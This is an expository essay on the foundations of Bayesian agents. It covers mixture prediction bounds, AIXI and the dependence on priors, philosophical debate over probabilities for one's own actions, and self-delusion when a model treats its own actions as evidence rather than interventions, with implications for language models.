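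When chance is involved, even an agent that knows the true probabilities will often guess wrong, so it is more useful to measure how far the mixture's probabilities are from the true ones. Veness and colleagues sum the squared differences over all possible sensations and all steps, and show that the expected total is at most ln(1/w) for any sequence of actions. At each step, the squared error is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the mixture's prediction from the truth. By the chain rule, the expected divergences at each step add up to the divergence for the whole sequence, which is the expected logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the mixture's. This ratio is at most 1/w because of dominance.

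Suppose the hold button works. After a toss and a reading of 1, the agent gives a probability of 0.59 to another 1 if it presses hold, while the true probability is 0.68. The squared errors for the two possible readings add up to about 0.016. The expected total of these squared errors over an unlimited future can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693, so the errors have to shrink towards zero.

A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gives a stronger result. In the realizable case, the agent's probabilities come to agree with the true ones for every future event, including events that no finite amount of evidence could settle. In Leike's example, if every raven the agent will ever meet is black, its belief that all ravens are black approaches 1, even though it has only ever seen finitely many ravens.

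These results hold for the actions the agent actually takes. Both candidates give the same probabilities for tosses, so an agent that only ever tosses the coin predicts its readings perfectly from the start, and its belief that the hold button works stays at 0.5 forever. Its predictions converge in the sense of the theorem without the agent learning anything about the law.

The agent could even have a good reason to keep tossing. Suppose it gets a utility of 1 if the coin ends a round on 1, and pressing "hold" reduces its utility by 0.2. After a reading of 1, holding raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 if the button works and makes no difference if it is broken. The average gain is 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 lost by pressing. An agent that considers one round at a time therefore never presses the button, and never finds out whether pressing it would have gained 0.1 every time.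 An agent that plans over many rounds with the mixture may accept a loss in the first few to find out, because its expected utility includes the value of what it would learn. But it will only do this if, given its weights, the experiment increases its expected utility.

### AIXI, the most general mixture

All of these guarantees require the truth to be among the candidates, so there is an obvious reason to include as many as possible. Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture over everything that a computer program could generate, in work on prediction published in 1964. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes the aim as universal reliability, meaning that the predictor eventually gets every computable pattern right. Marcus Hutter added actions in 2000. His agent, AIXI, chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward according to the mixture

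ξ(o ‖ a) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) ν(o ‖ a)

where each sensation includes a reward. K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so AIXI considers every hypothesis in the class but favours simple ones.

Another way to build nearly the same function uses a universal machine, which can run any program. The machine receives the agent's actions as they happen, and a fair coin toss determines each bit of its program. AIXI's probability for o given a is then the probability that the machine's output begins with o. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, treat the two definitions as equivalent, though the probabilities they give may differ.

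This version also shows what kind of environments the sum includes. One can estimate the probability of o by running every program for a while and adding 2^(−length) for each one that has produced o so far. Running the programs for longer can only raise the estimate, which approaches the correct value, but no one can tell at any stage how far below that value it still is. A function is lower semicomputable if a computation can approach it from below in this way. AIXI's candidate environments are all the lower semicomputable functions from actions to probabilities of sensations in which later actions don't affect earlier sensations.

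The probabilities in such a function may add up to less than 1. Imagine a program that tosses a coin at each step, prints the next sensation if it lands heads, and otherwise computes forever without printing anything. Its probabilities for the next sensation add up to 0.5. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that no algorithm can identify all such programs, so the sum has to include them. This makes AIXI's belief function a semimeasure, which is like a probability function except that its total may be less than 1.

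The missing probability could be the chance that the agent dies or the world ends, or it could mean that some hypotheses have stopped making predictions. The interpretation can change what the agent should do. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step, and the risky one gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction. The first reward counts for half its value, the second for a quarter, and so on. If the missing probability is death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If the agent instead rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, always taking the risk is worth 2. A third approach treats the missing part as total ignorance and assumes the worst about it, which for sums of rewards gives the same values as death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability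 tends to match a real chance of dying, so interpreting it as death looks more like a convention than a finding about the agent's chance of survival.

If the true environment μ is computable, the bound from Veness and colleagues becomes K(μ) ln 2, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. If that program is 1,000 bits long, AIXI's total expected squared error is at most 693. The expected number of steps with a squared error of 0.01 or more is therefore at most 69,300, no matter how long AIXI runs.

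No machine can run AIXI. Leike shows that no algorithm's successive approximations always converge to AIXI's exact choices, but an algorithm can converge to choices within any fixed margin of optimal. Veness and colleagues built a working agent by replacing the sum over all programs with a weighted average over much simpler models that predict the next bit of input from only a limited number of recent bits.

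### How much the prior matters

The same evidence can move agents' predictions in opposite directions if their priors differ. A commenter on royf's post imagined drawing three red jelly beans in a row from a bowl. If the bowl started with ten red beans and ten white ones, the probability that the next bean is red falls to 7/17, or about 0.41. If a monkey filled the bowl by choosing each bean's colour with probability 0.5, the probability stays at 0.5. If the proportion of red beans is unknown and every proportion is equally likely, the probability rises to 4/5, which is what the counting method gives if both counts start at 1. A prior of zero is worse than a misleading one because no amount of evidence can raise it.

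For prediction alone, a universal mixture limits the damage. Its weights depend on the choice of universal machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. But any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes the bound on errors only by a constant. (The constant can be larger than the number of steps the agent will live, and the bound is then no help.)

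Leike and Hutter show that nothing comparable holds once the agent chooses actions. They first construct a machine for an agent with two possible actions and a lifetime of m steps. The first m bits of each program determine, step by step, whether the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. Because these bits are random, the agent believes that its actions don't affect what it will see, so every policy looks equally good. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machine is contrived, because it has no program shorter than m bits.

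The second construction works for long lifetimes too. It starts with any computable policy, however foolish, and adds a world that behaves just like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives it zero reward forever after the first departure. This world gets a weight of about 0.99, and the ordinary mixture gets the rest. Every environment in the class still has a positive weight, so all the theorems about prediction apply. But as long as the agent obeys, both parts of the mixture give the same probabilities to everything it sees, so the 0.99 never changes. Disobeying is worth at most 0.01 of the maximum reward. The agent will therefore follow the policy for as long as it expects to earn more than that, and it never collects the evidence that would prove it wrong. The agent that wouldn't give up reward to test the hold button has the same problem, but here planning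 further ahead doesn't help.

This also weakens the claim that AIXI is optimal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines this optimality as achieving the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. These weights are AIXI's own, so an agent with the dogmatic prior is also optimal by its own weights. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's optimality is relative to the choice of machine, and nobody has found a convincing way to single out a natural one. Exploration avoids the trap in some settings. Leike proves that an agent can approach the best achievable reward by repeatedly picking a candidate at random according to the posterior weights and acting for a while as if it were true. However, this result concerns average performance, and the method can't undo a fatal early mistake.

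A small prior weight does more harm when an agent only approximates the mixture, for example with a trained neural network. Suppose the approximation loses η bits compared with the exact mixture, averaged over all the candidates. An environment with weight w contributes only a fraction w of this average, so its own loss could be as large as η/w. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that this worst case can occur for prediction without actions. For infinitely many environments, the total error can grow in proportion to η × 2^K, where K is the environment's complexity. If η is 0.001 and the weight is 2^(−20), the exact mixture's error bound depends on a term of 20 bits, and the approximation adds a term of about 1,049 bits.

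Suwandi extends the result to agents that act, and finds that rare actions can multiply the error that comes from rare environments. Training data constrain the approximation only for the situations and actions that came up under the policy that generated the data. An agent that plans with the approximation will tend to favour untested actions about which it is too optimistic. The exact mixture keeps its prior beliefs about an action that nobody has tried, but a network trained only on tosses could match the mixture perfectly on all its data and still predict anything for "hold".

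## Does the agent need probabilities for its own actions?

A network trained only on tosses can be wrong about holding because its data reflect the agent's habits as well as the world's rules. Exact probabilities can also mix the two. The agent's function, P(states, sensations ‖ actions), separates them because it doesn't specify how likely the agent is to take each action. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether an agent deciding what to do should also have beliefs about what it will do.

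### Adding a policy and taking it out again

A joint function gives probabilities to actions as well as to states and sensations. To build one, multiply the agent's function by a policy, as in Massey's product:

J(states, actions, sensations) = P(actions ‖ sensations) × P(states, sensations ‖ actions)

Any policy can supply the probabilities for the agent's actions. A policy's probabilities add up to 1 at each step, as the κ factors do, so the joint function also adds up to 1.

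The reverse conversion divides the policy out, one step at a time. Let J(h, a) be the joint probability of a history h followed by action a, with the hidden states summed out. Then:

P(o | h, a) = J(h, a, o) / J(h, a)

Multiplying these ratios over all the steps recovers the environment channel. (Dividing once by the probability of the whole action sequence would give ordinary conditioning instead.) But the ratios are defined only where J(h, a) is positive.

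Suppose the agent with the covered coin has tossed and read 1, so it gives face 1 a probability of 0.8. The probability that it will read another 1 is 0.68 if it holds and 0.5 if it tosses. Here is the joint function for the next step under two policies.

| Next action and reading | Agent holds with probability 0.9 | Agent is certain to hold |
|---|---|---|
| hold, 1 | 0.612 | 0.68 |
| hold, 0 | 0.288 | 0.32 |
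| toss, 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| toss, 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Under the first policy, the probability of a 1 after a toss is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, which is correct. Under the second, it is 0/0, which is undefined. The right-hand column would be the same if the next toss were certain to land on 1.

That matters for the decision. If the agent gets a utility of 1 when the coin ends on 1, holding is worth 0.8. Tossing is worth 0.5, but would be worth 1 if the next toss were certain to land on 1. An agent that had only the right-hand column couldn't tell whether holding was right.

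The loss grows over time. A policy that fixes every action gives positive probability to only 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible histories over ten steps.

### Actions of probability zero

One remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. Frank Ramsey had a similar idea in 1929. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote his remark that a degree of belief in q given p is "evidently possible to have without a definite degree of belief in p". Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), supports the same remedy on general grounds. A proposition's probability given itself should be 1 even if the proposition has no probability, but the ratio definition would leave it undefined.

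An agent whose beliefs leave some probabilities undefined still has to be consistent. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz suggests testing whether the missing probabilities can be filled in so that every conditional probability equals the usual ratio wherever the condition has a positive probability. The agent's function passes this test because multiplying it by any policy fills them in this way.

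The other remedy keeps the ratio and gives every action at least a small probability. If the agent holds with probability 0.999, the two "toss" entries become 0.0005 each, and their ratio is still right. This follows the principle that whatever is possible should have a positive probability. Many philosophers, including Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis, have defended some version of it, though Hájek rejects it. Game theorists use a similar device, the "trembling hand", which gives each player a negligible chance of making any move by accident.

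Small probabilities keep the agent's conditional beliefs defined, but whoever fills in the table needs those beliefs first. The two entries of 0.0005 are equal only because κ gives each reading the same probability after a toss. The remedy also commits the agent to believing that it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of tossing, and it may have no grounds for that belief. And an accidental toss might be evidence of a fault that also affects the sensor. It is simpler to take the conditional function as basic. An agent that is still learning κ may have good reason to toss now and then, but that is a reason to change its policy, not to add an imagined chance of accidental tosses to its beliefs.

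The conditional function has a cost of its own. An agent with no probabilities for its actions can't have an unconditional probability for anything that depends on them. Rabinowicz gives the formula. If E depends on whether the agent does A, then:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

If the agent gives probability 0.662 to the next reading being 1, its probability of holding must be (0.662 − 0.5) / (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.9, even if it has never considered how likely it is to hold. Rabinowicz shows that conditional beliefs in both directions also determine this probability. If the agent has a probability for each reading given each action and for each action given each reading, the probability of holding can usually be found by solving two equations in two unknowns.

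Hájek counts this spread as an objection to doing without such probabilities. Without them, someone choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, whose wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, couldn't have any probability for "my wife will be worried". That does sound strange for a person, but the double-bar function works the same way. It has no probability for the next reading until someone supplies an action, and the agent can still compare its options.

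### Bets on one's own actions

Some philosophers go further and hold that an agent can't sensibly have probabilities for the actions it is choosing between. Spohn, in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977), criticized two well-known decision theories for including such probabilities. Isaac Levi summarized the view as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Rabinowicz separates two claims. According to the weak thesis, an agent making a choice doesn't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1. According to the strong thesis, it doesn't give them probabilities at all. Both theses concern only the present choice, and Levi allows an agent to predict what it will choose next week.

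Spohn's first argument uses the traditional way of measuring beliefs, which is to offer bets. If someone thinks that 10 is a fair price for a bet that pays 15 if it rains, their probability for rain is 2/3, and 4 is then a fair price for a bet that pays 6. Bets on one's own actions don't follow this pattern. To use Rabinowicz's numbers, suppose tossing the coin is worth 4 less to the agent than holding it, and someone offers the agent a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if it tosses. The agent should take the bet and toss, because the net gain of 5 is more than the 4 it loses by tossing. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the net gain is only 2, so the agent should refuse. The ratio of price to prize is the same in both bets, but the agent's choice depends on the size of the gain, so there is no fair ratio from which to read a probability.

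Rabinowicz finds a gap in this argument. The agent should take the first bet only if it is sure that it would then toss, which requires being sure that it will act rationally. But an agent that is sure of this, and can work out which action is rational, is sure what it will do, which the weak thesis rules out. A repaired version needs only the premise that offering the bet makes tossing more likely, so the offer changes the probability it is meant to measure. But bets on next week's actions have the same effect, so the repaired argument would also rule out predictions that Levi wants to keep. One could imagine that the agent forgets each bet as soon as it makes it, so that its motives next week are unaffected, but an agent choosing now has no time to forget.

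Levi's own argument starts with an agent that prefers one option. Say that holding is worth 0.8 and tossing 0.5, and someone offers a bet that pays 1 if the agent holds. If the agent buys the bet for 0.99 and holds, the total is worth 0.81, which is more than holding without the bet. The same is true at any price below 1, so if betting rates are probabilities, the agent must be certain that it will hold. In Levi's view, an option that the agent is certain it won't take is no longer an option. That leaves only the best option, so the rules of rational choice can't exclude anything. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent has probabilities for its options.

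Rabinowicz replies that an agent can be willing to hold *and* bet without being willing to bet when the bet is considered on its own. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve and accelerate, but won't want to accelerate if there is any doubt about swerving. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that such doubt cannot arise here, because by hypothesis the agent controls both the bet and the action, so the combination is one of its options. An agent that considers the bet on its own and wonders whether it will hold is predicting its action instead of deliberating about it.

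Levi seems right about that, but the answer removes the reason for treating the betting rate as a probability. A rate of 1 on holding reflects the agent's preference for holding and its power to do so. Levi agrees that the rate, if there is one, doesn't reveal a degree of belief. Liu and Price make the same point about Ramsey's theory, which defines degrees of belief by choices among gambles. A gamble on the agent's own action simply adds a prize to that action.

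The two sides therefore agree that ordinary bets can't measure these beliefs, but disagree about what follows. Rabinowicz and Hájek conclude that a person's degree of belief can differ from the rate at which they would bet. For example, Hájek expects to fall asleep tonight, but would expect it much less after taking a bet that pays a million dollars for falling asleep. That change wouldn't show that Hájek had no belief about it before the bet.

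Rabinowicz also describes a bet that could work in principle. The agent agrees to a price and a prize, and the other party then decides who buys the bet and who sells it. Suppose the agent thinks it will hold with probability 0.9, and the bet pays 10 if it does. At a price of 9, both sides of the bet are worth nothing on average. At a price of 8, buying is worth 1 and selling is worth −1. If the agent has no idea which side it will get and cautiously judges the offer by the worse one, it accepts only at 9. Since it doesn't know its side, the offer gives it no new motive to hold or toss. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare.

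### Do these probabilities do any work?

Spohn's other argument, which doesn't depend on bets, is that the probability an agent assigns to taking an option makes no difference to its choice. The agent takes the option it likes best, and how much it likes an option depends on what would follow from taking it. The policy term in the formula for expected utility describes the policy being evaluated, not the agent's forecast of what it will do. For example, the agent gets a value of 0.8 for holding and 0.5 for tossing whether it is 90% or 10% sure that it will hold.

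By 2007, Levi's main objection to a deliberating agent having probabilities for its own options was that they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" and that the agent must not use them to calculate expected utilities. He grants that the agent could have them without contradicting itself.

Hájek replies by listing uses for an agent's probabilities for its own actions. One is in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, where an option's value depends on the probability of each outcome given the option. Jeffrey defines this conditional probability as a ratio with the option's own probability as the denominator. This example shows only that the ratio definition needs action probabilities. Hájek would rather take conditional probabilities as basic, and Rabinowicz thinks a version of Jeffrey's theory could do so. Levi says that the theories to survive are those that evaluate options by the probabilities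 of their consequences given the option. The opponents therefore both recommend using the conditional probability function here.

Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, another of Hájek's examples, does use probabilities for options. The agent starts undecided, with some probability for each option, and calculates their expected utilities. It then raises the probability of any option whose expected utility is above the average, weighted by its current probabilities, and repeats this until it has nearly settled on one. If the agent with the coin starts at even odds, that average is 0.65. Holding is worth 0.8, so its probability keeps rising. The agent ends up holding whatever its initial probabilities, as long as holding starts with some chance. The initial probabilities would matter if the agent's inclination were evidence about the hidden state, because the expected utilities would then change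 with its inclination.

Rabinowicz suggests a more modest use for these probabilities. The agent should spend less time thinking about an option that looks unattractive and that it is unlikely to choose. This is sensible for an agent that can't examine everything, though a rough guess at the option's value would work nearly as well.

Probabilities for an agent's own actions are most clearly useful when those actions come later. In *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply to Hájek, Vavova takes a case from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. Someone is thinking of running a marathon but has kept only about 30% of past exercise resolutions. In a variant, the same person trains reliably but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. Vavova argues that the runner shouldn't treat them alike, because keeping up the training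 is up to the runner and winning the lottery isn't. Treating the training as a lottery would be a factual mistake and could bring about the predicted failure.

But Vavova points out that the failure rate still matters, because a smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may try in a way that guarantees failure, such as without any support. She concludes that deliberating about an action complicates predicting it but doesn't make prediction impossible.

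In the coin game, whether an agent should play can depend on its forecast of its later actions. With the best policy (toss, hold after a 1, toss again after a 0), the game is worth 0.65. Suppose it costs 0.6 to play. An agent that will follow the best policy should pay. If it will press the wrong button at the second step with probability q, the game is worth 0.65 − 0.3q, and paying is a mistake once q is more than 1/6. An agent that can bind itself to a policy doesn't need q, because it can compare whole policies, but any other agent needs to forecast its later actions when it decides whether to play. It can put that forecast into the policy term for the second step and leave the first step open, without changing κ.

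### Deciding and predicting

Hájek also objects that the strong thesis breaks the rule that Bayesian agents change their beliefs only by conditioning on evidence. Before dinner, someone might give a probability of one half to ordering red wine. Under the thesis, they must lose this probability when they start to deliberate and have a probability again once they have decided, though neither change comes from new evidence. It also seems odd that a stranger could have a probability for the order while the person ordering, who knows far more about their own leanings, could not.

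Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common and harmless. They imagine a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75%, but she doesn't have a new figure yet. Any reasoner that takes time to update will have intervals like this.

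Liu and Price's deeper argument borrows an idea from Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than searching your mind for a belief about rain. Moran calls this transparency, meaning that you answer a question about your belief by answering a question about the world. Liu and Price say that you likewise answer "What am I going to do?" by answering "What should I do?". In their example, the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether he will have toast today, and also whether he expects to order toast today. While the guest is still deciding, he can only answer the second question by going back to the first.

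James Joyce, a philosopher who defends probabilities for one's own actions, accepts much of this. Liu and Price report that Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. In Joyce's view, beliefs about one's own actions help *cause* the actions without justifying them. As the agent comes to see holding as the better option, it becomes more confident that it will decide to hold, and when it is certain, it has decided. Becoming more confident of something because it seems better would be wishful thinking about the weather, but it is legitimate about a decision because the belief makes itself true. For the same reason, Joyce says that a deliberating agent may ignore its earlier evidence about what it is likely to do.

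Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words, since Joyce counts an intention as a kind of belief and Levi, like Ramsey, doesn't. Liu and Price also concede that the strong thesis fails if "agent" is defined broadly enough. For example, a person and a phone that predicts their orders could count as a single agent, which would have a probability for ordering toast throughout the deliberation.

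That concession limits what transparency can settle here. Transparency describes the position of someone who takes responsibility for a choice, and it doesn't stop a designer from storing a forecast of the agent's behaviour beside its beliefs about the world. Hájek's complaint about vanishing probabilities doesn't favour the joint function either. An agent that sets its forecast aside while it deliberates drops the policy term from Massey's product and leaves the other term unchanged. Simpler arguments do bear on the choice of function. The conditional function is enough to evaluate every option, it still works for actions the agent will never take, and any forecast of the agent's conduct can be multiplied in later.

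Scott Garrabrant, who works on agent foundations, has proposed a more general restriction, that Bayesian probability suits only things that an agent neither observes nor influences. The agent already knows what it has observed. The usual justifications of probability fail for things it influences, because they assume that the facts don't depend on what the agent believes about them. Garrabrant's example is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence", which is true if the agent gives it a probability below 1/2 and false otherwise. Probability still suits a coin that has already landed under a cover, because the agent hasn't observed how it landed.

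Taken literally, the restriction would also exclude the next face of the coin, which the agent influences by tossing or holding. Garrabrant answers that future observations depend partly on things outside the agent's influence, and that the agent should use probabilities for those. The double bar makes a similar division. Once the action is given, nothing else about the agent affects the coin, so the probability of the next face doesn't depend on what the agent believes. This fails if the agent's beliefs affect the world other than through its actions, for example if someone reads its probabilities and turns the coin over accordingly.

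## Is an action in this function evidence or an intervention?

The double bar prevents an agent that plans to toss the coin and then hold it from treating the later hold as evidence about the first reading. Another mistake is still possible when whoever chose the action knew something that the agent doesn't. "Given action a" can mean learning that a happened, which is evidence about whatever led to it, or setting a from outside, which is an intervention and gives no evidence about the action's usual causes. The two meanings can give different probabilities when something hidden influences both the action and the outcome.

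### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the difference with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement has probability 0.5. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box that contains it. Someone builds a probability model from records of the expert's choices. An agent that doesn't know where the prize is then copies the expert by choosing as the model predicts.

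Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box opened and o what is inside. The model has three parts:

- P(θ) = 0.5 for each box.
- P(a | θ) = 1 if a is the box with the prize, and 0 otherwise.
- P(o = prize | θ, a) = 1 if a is the box with the prize, and 0 otherwise.

Summed over θ, the model gives each choice probability 0.5, so the agent picks at random. Suppose it picks box 1. If it treats this choice as evidence, Bayes' rule gives:

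P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The agent is now certain that it will find the prize. It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. But a randomly chosen box contains the prize only half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the agent has mistaken its own action for evidence about the world.

The remedy is to treat the choice as an intervention, written do(a). This replaces the expert's rule, P(a | θ), with the agent's own rule, Q(a), which can't depend on θ because the agent doesn't know θ. Q(a) then cancels:

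P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 0.5 × Q(1) / (0.5 × Q(1) + 0.5 × Q(1)) = 0.5

The probability of finding the prize is therefore 0.5. Once the agent has looked inside, the two posteriors are, up to scaling:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

They differ only by the factor P(a | θ), which is the evidence that the action provides about θ.

| Belief that the prize is (or was) in box 1, after opening box 1 | Action as evidence | Action as intervention |
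|---|---|---|
| Before looking inside | 1 | 0.5 |
| After finding the prize | 1 | 1 |
| After finding the frog | 0/0, undefined | 0 |

The deluded agent finds a frog half the time and then has no beliefs left to update, because it gave the frog a probability of 0.

The second formula is the belief update from earlier, with θ as a hidden state that never changes. That update ignores the policy because an agent can't act on information it hasn't seen. The expert does act on information the agent hasn't seen, so an onlooker who watches the expert open box 1 is right to be certain of a prize. The agent goes wrong by applying the same inference to its own choice.

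This can happen even when the expert is imperfect. Ortega and colleagues also describe a gambling machine with five arms, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows the best arm but pulls it only 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. If a copying agent treats its own pulls as evidence, each pull multiplies by six the odds that the pulled arm, rather than any one of the others, is the best. A payout then triples those odds and a failure divides them by three, so even a pull that fails doubles them overall. After five straight failures on one arm, the agent believes with probability 0.89 that this arm is the best. An agent that treats its pulls as interventions gives it a probability of about 0.001.

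In Ortega and colleagues' simulations, two of the three agents that treated their pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm, while all three that treated them as interventions found the best one. The arithmetic is better evidence than these runs, though, because the printed runs are oddly repetitive. One agent pulls the same arm 19 times out of 20, although an agent that copies this expert should never pull any arm with a probability above 0.6.

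### Why the joint probabilities are not enough

In the expert's records, the prize is in box 1 or box 2 with probability 0.5 each, and the expert always opens the box that contains it. The records would be the same if someone picked a box at random and a host put the prize in it before it was opened. In that case, choosing box 1 would guarantee a prize, so P(prize | do(a)) would be 1, instead of 0.5 as in the expert's case. As Ortega and colleagues stress, an agent has to know the causal order to work out the effect of an intervention, and the joint probabilities don't contain that order.

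The kernel κ specifies whether choosing a box changes where the prize is. Under κ, the prize stays where it is in the expert's world and moves to the chosen box in the host's world. These two kernels give the same joint probabilities when each is combined with a suitable rule for choosing boxes.

This limits the use of the double bar when it is calculated from data. The first factor in the step-by-step product is P(o_1 | a_1), which is 1 in the expert's records. The product can't remove the effect of a hidden cause that preceded both the action and the sensation. Dividing a policy out of a joint function therefore recovers the right environment channel only if the policy depended on nothing but the visible history.

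An agent that doesn't know which story is true can mix them, and if it gives each a probability of 0.5, it expects a prize with probability 0.75. Seeing one frog rules out the host, and seeing one prize raises the host's probability to 2/3. But the evidence doesn't always help. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which studies agents with probabilities over rival causal models, describes an agent that stays deluded forever because the results of its chosen action fit its false model perfectly.

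The two readings agree when the agent can see the hidden cause, θ. If a label shows where the prize is, the agent already knows θ and learns nothing more from its own choice. The readings also agree if the expert used only information the agent also has. For example, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) trained language models on 32,000 runs of an expert algorithm called UCB, which chooses between slot-machine arms using only past pulls and payouts. The models did about as well as UCB itself.

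Control theorists avoid the error by leaving the controller out of the probability model. In their notation, as Ortega and colleagues explain, an action is a label that selects one distribution from a family, with one distribution for opening box 1 and another for opening box 2. The model has no P(a | θ) to multiply by, so the posterior is correct without any adjustment. The agent's function P(states, sensations ‖ actions) works the same way.

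An agent can learn the family of distributions by acting, provided that its actions are interventions. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), an action is an intervention only if the agent's control signal sets the variable independently of the variable's usual causes and of any chance influences on it. Opening a box based on a coin toss meets this condition, but the expert's choice doesn't, because θ determines it.

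### Copying an expert who knows more

A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. A language model learns from text by people who knew things they didn't write down. When the model acts, its outputs become part of the sequence it predicts from. If it treats them like text that people wrote, it is in the same position as the agent with the two boxes.

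Ortega had already argued in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (2010) that an agent should update differently on its inputs and its outputs. Under the resulting rule, the agent draws a value of θ from its current beliefs, does what the expert would do if that value were true, and learns only from the result. This is Thompson sampling, a long-established method for balancing exploration and reward. *Vintix II* (2026) reports behaviour consistent with such sampling in a model trained on many control tasks, on the grounds that the model's choices become less random as it sees more examples. But growing certainty is weak evidence for it, since a deluded agent also becomes more certain.

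Ortega and colleagues also propose a way to train a model to treat its actions as interventions. The model acts, an expert who can see θ shows what action they would have taken, and training raises the probability the model assigns to the expert's action. The sequence then continues from the model's action, not the expert's. Because the model chose its past actions without seeing θ, they carry no information about θ beyond what the earlier history provides, and the model learns to ignore them as evidence.

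Recordings can't provide this training. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A recording that does start with box 2 may come from a world where the prize was in box 2. More recordings would have the same problem. Ortega and colleagues left this case open, noting that it requires assumptions about the hidden cause. Some cases are solvable with enough such assumptions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a causal diagram to test whether an imitator can match an expert who sees more than it does.

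Curing the delusion doesn't give the agent the expert's knowledge. A proof in *PAST* (2026) uses a task in which a string of T bits succeeds only if all its bits are the same. The teacher sees a hidden bit and always succeeds by repeating it. The student can't see the bit and guesses at random, so it succeeds with probability 0.002 when T is 10. At each position in the student's string, the teacher's advice averages to an even split between 0 and 1. The student already guesses this way, so it learns nothing from the advice.

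Language models are now commonly trained with teachers that have extra information. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, count more than two hundred works on methods where a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen, for example, the solution. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, show how this can make a model worse. They trained a mathematical reasoning model on 800 correct answers that it had written with the solution in view, and its score on a competition test, AIME 2024, fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they instead trained it on 800 correct answers written without the solution, it scored 51.0%.

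The answers written with the solution in view were short and confident. In a separate comparison, they contained an average of about 9 words such as "wait" and "maybe", compared with 183 in unaided answers. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model learned a style that presupposes information it won't have. This is close to copying the expert with the boxes. However, they attribute the damage to the loss of expressed doubt, and they didn't test whether the model treats its own words as evidence.

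Experiments on errors come closer to answering that question. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts at a problem into the context of 11 models. Performance fell by 10–20%, and the new errors resembled the old ones in structure. This happened even when the models received outside feedback or correctly checked the attempts themselves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model could carry out longer tasks if it saw only its most recent turns, and therefore fewer of its past mistakes.

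Self-delusion would explain these results if the hidden cause is the writer's ability. A mistake in a text is evidence that the writer is weak, and a model that treats its own mistakes as such evidence will predict more mistakes and then make them. But simple copying of patterns would produce much the same results. One could separate the two explanations by presenting the same words once as the model's own guess and once as the work of someone better informed. A model that treats its outputs as interventions should learn about the hidden facts only when the words are attributed to the informed writer.

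The design of these networks does not force the mistake. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) proves that a transformer, the standard language-model network, can approximate a broad class of interactive learners over a fixed number of steps. One example is an agent that uses tools to find a hidden target. The agent's choice of tool determines how probable each result is for each possible target, and it updates its beliefs only on the result.

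A related failure can occur without a hidden cause. Suppose most of the recorded players who made a bold opening move then played badly. A model of these records correctly predicts that the move is usually followed by a loss, so an agent that relies on the model avoids it, even if it is the best move for a player who continues well. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) calls this predictor-policy incoherence. In the model, the opening move is evidence about the player's later moves. The agent can correct the mistake by using its own policy to predict those moves.

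### When the agent's own choice has a hidden cause

An agent that knows it isn't the expert can avoid the delusion without the do notation by building its joint function with its own policy instead of the expert's. Ordinary conditioning then gives 0.5. The evidence and intervention readings disagree about an agent's own action only if that action shares a hidden cause with the outcome. Decision theorists have long argued about what to do in such cases.

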